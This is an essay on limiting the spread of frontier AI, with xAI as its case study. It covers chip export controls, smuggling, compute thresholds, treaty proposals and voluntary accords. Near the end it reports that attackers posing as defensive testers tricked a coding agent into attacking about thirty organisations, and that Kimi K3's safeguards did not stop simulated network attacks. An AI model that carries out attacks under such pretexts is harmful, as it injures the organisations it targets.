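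The argument for limiting the spread of frontier AI is strongest where one successful attack could kill thousands or millions. Suppose one person in a million would attempt such an attack if a model could guide them through it. A model with 10,000 users would have about a 1% chance of reaching such a person, while one with 100 million users would reach about a hundred, and society's defences would have to stop all of them.

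Toner agrees that attackers exist and that nobody is ready for them, but she thinks indefinite nonproliferation would be oppressive and ineffective. She compares it to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where a bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but would end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that real nuclear controls had a physical bottleneck and still took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation.

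Frontier AI has a bottleneck of this kind because a developer needs tens of thousands of specialised chips, but a model that runs on a single computer has none. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) adds that controlling development and diffusion becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. xAI, Moonshot and Xiaomi have all added to that number. The paper also says that such control blocks useful applications along with harmful ones.

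### Six points where a policy could act

xAI's history can't show whether a government could have kept it out, because none tried. It was an American company buying legal chips for a legal purpose. But its history does show which obstacles cost it time, and where a rule could have added to the delay.

| Point | Did it slow xAI? | Could it slow a similar entrant? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Somewhat, through queues | Yes, more than anything else |
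| Power and sites | Little, because xAI ran turbines without permits | Yes, by months, if regulators act early |
| Staff | No | Hardly, in the United States |
| Publications | No, they helped | Only by withholding new methods |
| Model weights | No, xAI trained its own models | No, but older abilities spread this way |
| Model outputs | No, despite OpenAI's terms | Slightly |

Chips are the strongest point of control because nearly all of them come from one company. A government could require a licence for every order above, say, 10,000 chips, and Nvidia would have to turn unlicensed buyers away. But Musk moved 12,000 H100s from Tesla's order to X's, and an owner of several companies might get round the rule in a similar way, by ordering chips through one company and using them in another, unless the licence also covered transfers.

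Electricity matters less on its own, but environmental law could have delayed Grok 3 by at least two months if Memphis had enforced it against the first turbines. Restricting staff would be much harder, because a state that wanted to prevent a team like xAI's from forming would have to control where thousands of people worked. Publications are already mostly beyond control. OpenAI's secrecy about o1 delayed xAI's first reasoning model by at most five months.

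Governments have begun to restrict access to models too. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic to apply for licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). A rule like this would have made it harder for xAI to train on a rival's outputs, but only by cutting off every other American customer as well.

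### Finding a large data centre

A site that draws 100 megawatts is hard to hide because it uses about as much electricity as 80,000 American homes and releases nearly all of it as heat. At Colossus's 1.5 kilowatts per chip, it would run about 67,000 H100s, which would need some 200 days to train Grok 3. A government that could spot every site of this size would therefore find most projects on xAI's scale before they finished.

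People with cameras and drones could count turbines at Memphis and Southaven, and SemiAnalysis could count chillers. Chinese sites are visible too. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

But a picture of a site's chillers doesn't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers. Even the number of turbines in Southaven became public through correspondence with the state, not from aerial images. An entrant could also spread its chips over ten sites of 10 megawatts each, which would look much more like ordinary data centres, although slow connections between them would make training less efficient.

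Governments may also have little time to act. The public heard about the Memphis site in June 2024, and xAI began training on 22 July. A government that first had to pass a law would almost certainly have missed the start of training, though it would have had about eight months before Grok 3's release.

Detection also matters for deterrence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to hack or even bomb a rival's data centres to sabotage its bid for dominance in AI, but that threat works only against sites they can find.

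### Amodei's argument for controlling chips

Dario Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* is the best-known defence of American restrictions on chip exports. It appeared in January 2025, a week or so after DeepSeek released R1. Amodei argued that cheaper training does not reduce the need for chips, because when a better method halves the cost of a given result, developers keep spending as much and train a better model. He expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and that it would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027.

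American companies would certainly have those chips, so in his view the outcome depended on whether China could get them. If it could not, the United States and its allies would lead for a time, and that lead might become lasting because AI can help build better AI.

DeepSeek's success did not change his mind. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 chips, and xAI had only two to three times as many in Colossus, but he expected the gap to widen as the controls took hold. He was not very worried about smuggling on a larger scale. He thought $1 billion of trade could be hidden but $10 billion would be hard to hide, and a million chips might be physically difficult to smuggle.

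Amodei runs Anthropic, which would benefit from weaker Chinese competitors, but Toner has no such interest and partly agrees with him. She calls chip controls useless for stopping somebody with eight chips in a basement, but a much more realistic way to limit how many organisations can build a world-class cluster. She is less happy with how vaguely governments explain the controls, and complained to the podcast host Robert Wiblin that there was very little agreement on what they were for.

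### What export controls had done by late 2026

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. China's share of the world's AI computing power is small, though estimates vary with what they count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Counting by location, Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and estimates China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (90% range: 1.8 million to 4.8 million), or 14% of a world total of 20 million.

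Chinese manufacturers have not filled the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory chips. David Feith cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei's 2026 output will be 1–2% of American production.

Smuggling has been much larger than Amodei expected. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's total and roughly what xAI owned at the time. The chips in the two largest alleged cases cost about $17,000 per H100-equivalent, and at that price 660,000 would be worth around $11 billion. Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025,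 while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Amodei was still partly right that smuggling is hard to hide, since indictments and news reports account for nearly 300,000 of those H100-equivalents. But most of this became public after the chips had left. Epoch AI notes that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier shipments. The controls also give governments no way to check where a chip is or who uses it after the sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) proposes to close this gap with mechanisms built into the hardware.

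American policy has also changed direction several times. In April 2025 the government restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and in July it allowed sales again in return for 15% of the revenue. In December it approved sales of the much stronger H200 for a 25% share, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership*. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) then limited shipments of a licensed chip to half the volume that American customers received. China also told its companies not to buy H20s. The years since 2022 are therefore not a test of one consistent policy.

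#### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could rent advanced chips instead of smuggling them. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send these chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains. But the same company could usually rent them from a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

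The Commerce Department issued a rule against this on 16 November 2026, after reports that it had ignored smuggling, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Days earlier, Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. He was under scrutiny for his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that investigators suspect of diverting chips to China (ETV Bharat, *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI*, 2026).

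Exporters now need a licence if a data centre, or several linked ones, will give Chinese companies access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. They also need one for shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, except to American companies that report on how the chips are used, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The limit is better suited to keeping Chinese companies from the moving frontier than from a fixed level of capability. At 40% efficiency, 750 H100s would need almost 50 years to train Grok 3, but they could repeat the 2.8 million chip-hours behind DeepSeek-V3 in about five months.

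#### How far the controls have set China back

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) concludes that the controls raised Chinese developers' costs, and that the developers adapted with export-compliant chips and more efficient models. Nobody can observe what they would have built with unlimited chips, but the cost of catching up allows a rough estimate. At the rates used earlier, matching the leader gets 15 times cheaper for each year a follower is willing to be behind. A cut in the follower's training compute therefore costs it

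delay in years = ln(factor of the cut) ÷ ln(15)

A follower with half the leader's compute is about three months behind, and one with a tenth is about ten months behind. At the faster catch-up rate that Scher found, a follower with a tenth of the compute is only about six months behind. The delay stays the same as long as the compute ratio holds, and grows only if the follower's compute falls further relative to the leader's.

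This is close to what has happened, since Chinese developers have trailed by seven months on average. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was only four to five months behind in July 2026. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese developers had built their latest models on Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. Singh reports the claim without confirming it. If DePue is right, Kimi K3 is weaker evidence against the controls, because Moonshot evaded them rather than managing without American chips.

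### An international halt

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments stop everybody, including today's leading AI companies, from prematurely building AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believe such AI would probably escape control. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable, and that a cautious country cannot remove the risk by stopping alone. An American pause might last around six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without enforcement elsewhere would last perhaps a couple of years.

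The draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s would need five years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

Such a treaty would have stopped xAI. Training Grok 3 took about 460 times the compute the treaty would allow, and the chips from Tesla's order alone would have been 750 times its limit on unmonitored hardware.

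Controlling chips would not be enough for long, so Scher and colleagues also want to ban research that makes general AI more capable. Sixteen H100s could complete a training run of 10²² operations in 18 days. If training became three times as efficient each year, a run of that size would, after about four years, match the results of one that takes 10²⁴ operations today. If efficiency rose 16-fold each year, this would take less than two years.

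Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would give up America's lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and create powers that a government could abuse. They also see no political will for it yet. Whether to accept these drawbacks depends mostly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. xAI's history provides no evidence about that likelihood, but it does illustrate the collective problem that Scher and colleagues describe. Musk has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation, and he has indicated that he joined the race because it would go on without him.

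### Voluntary agreements and pauses

On 29 September 2026, Musk signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence for xAI, together with the leaders of Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, each company committed to monitoring its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, having an internal team check that the monitoring works, bringing in an outside auditor, and putting an independent board committee in charge.

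The White House AI accord creates no legal duties and does not limit the size of training runs or the release of models. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) refers to "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", but only the signers have promised anything.

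The White House commitments of 2023 show how quickly a list of signers goes out of date. Seven companies made these voluntary safety commitments on 21 July, nine days after Musk announced xAI. They did not include xAI, but they did include Inflection, which had lost most of its staff to Microsoft eight months later. xAI joined similar commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, before it had reached the frontier. This shows that newcomers can be willing to sign, but an agreement cannot rely on them doing so.

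Nvidia, which signed the accord, could extend its commitments to entrants who had never signed by refusing to sell large clusters to developers without an outside auditor. The accord does not include this condition, and a refusal by a company with most of the market might well raise competition concerns.

An agreement to pause would be even more vulnerable to newcomers, because a pause gives them time to overtake the companies that stopped. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had stopped improving their models on the day Grok 3 launched, Grok 4 would have passed them within five months. At its recent pace, Moonshot would have needed about four months from August 2026 to pass Claude Fable 5. These estimates are probably a little short, since followers learn from the leaders' new models and would have fewer to learn from during a pause. But a pause longer than about half a year would need companies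 outside the leading group to agree to it.

### Laws that apply to any large developer

A law can cover companies that do not yet exist by setting a threshold. President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". California's SB 53 applies to developers that start a training run above 10²⁶ operations, and places heavier duties on those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

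Compute thresholds would have flagged xAI months before it released Grok 3. The 24,000 chips it rented from Oracle could perform 10²⁵ operations, the European threshold, in 12 days, so xAI probably crossed that threshold with Grok-2, at least six months before Grok 3. Colossus could perform 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. If all its chips were running in early September 2024, xAI crossed the 10²⁶ threshold in early October, more than four months before Grok 3's release.

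Only Biden's order was in force then, and President Trump revoked it four weeks before Grok 3's launch. The European duties for such models began in August 2025 and California's in January 2026. Colossus also shows that whether a threshold applies can depend on how one rounds a chip's speed. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, the 100,000 H100s in its first stage come to exactly 10²⁰, the order's threshold for a cluster.

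Revenue is a much worse test for newcomers. xAI had almost no revenue of its own when it reached the frontier. The social network X had plenty, and xAI would have met California's revenue test if the law counted X as an affiliate because Musk controlled both companies. A start-up with no sales and $6 billion from unrelated investors would not meet it.

Compute thresholds also miss efficient developers. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a third of the European threshold, and R1, the reasoning model built on it, was almost as good as OpenAI's o1. Lowering the threshold every year would catch more such models, but also a growing number of harmless projects.

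None of these laws would have kept xAI out of frontier AI. They require developers to assess risks, publish safety plans or report serious incidents, but a newcomer that complies may train as large a model as it can afford. The laws are therefore suitable for supervising new developers but not for limiting their number.

### States and groups without xAI's advantages

xAI had legal access to American chips, and it could build openly, hire freely and sell its product everywhere. China comes closest to xAI's position among those without such access. In the largest smuggling case, prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting servers with about 141,000 H100-equivalents, more computing power than the first stage of Colossus had. The indictment alleges that most of the servers went on to China, although it gives a specific figure for only $510 million of the $2.5 billion worth. But smugglers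 mostly sell to many buyers, and 100,000 chips in a hundred places can't train a Grok 3.

China as a whole could still train a frontier model. The cautious estimate was that a frontier training run in early 2027 would use 900,000 H100s, about a third of ChinaTalk's figure for the country's total chip supply. But the government would have to make competing companies pool their chips and divert many of them from paying customers.

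The xAI case is weaker evidence about other states. Money is not the main obstacle for a Gulf monarchy, but Woodward and Rogoyski note that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI. They advise small and middle powers to run models on their own machines and pool their resources rather than try to keep pace in training. xAI spent most of its money on chips, so a state with no access to them could learn little from its example.

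Terrorists and criminals can rent, steal or download a model, but they are not going to build a data centre like xAI's Colossus. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group pretended to be doing defensive testing and so tricked Anthropic's coding agent into attacking about thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. Keeping the model's weights secret did not prevent this, but Anthropic could detect the campaign and cut off the users.

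### Using the delay to prepare

Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can cut off their access to it. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results of tests that Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart ran on Kimi K3's hacking abilities in July 2026. The simulated attack on a company network had 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven.

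The closed models were further ahead in writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. They gained full control in about 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so ordinary customers could not have got the same results.

Toner proposes to treat such gaps as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which governments know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Governments could help power companies and hospitals repair their systems, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpile protective equipment. To lengthen the buffer, she supports limited delays to the release of new abilities and wants developers to forecast dangerous abilities earlier.

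The buffer may be too short. Open-weight models are six or seven months behind closed ones, so a warning that begins when a closed model first shows an ability leaves little time to replace old equipment or develop a vaccine. Woodward and Rogoyski think that AI may already be finding software flaws faster than organisations can fix them. Toner admits that her strategy might fail if several new threats arrived within a few years. But a government that relied on nonproliferation alone would have no defences when the ability spread anyway.

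Export controls can lengthen the buffer only by delaying the next model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that they cannot stop a Chinese lab from publishing weights it has already trained, and nobody can recall the copies.

A newcomer at the frontier can shorten the buffer, because any one developer can end it by publishing its model's weights. Suppose that each company near the frontier has a 10% chance of releasing a dangerous model's weights within six months, independently of the others. With three such companies, the chance of at least one release is 27%. With eight, it is 57%. xAI published Grok-1's weights four months after it first showed the model. The release did little harm because better models already existed. If xAI had published Grok 3's weights in February 2025, anyone with enough chips could have run a model two to four months behind the frontier.
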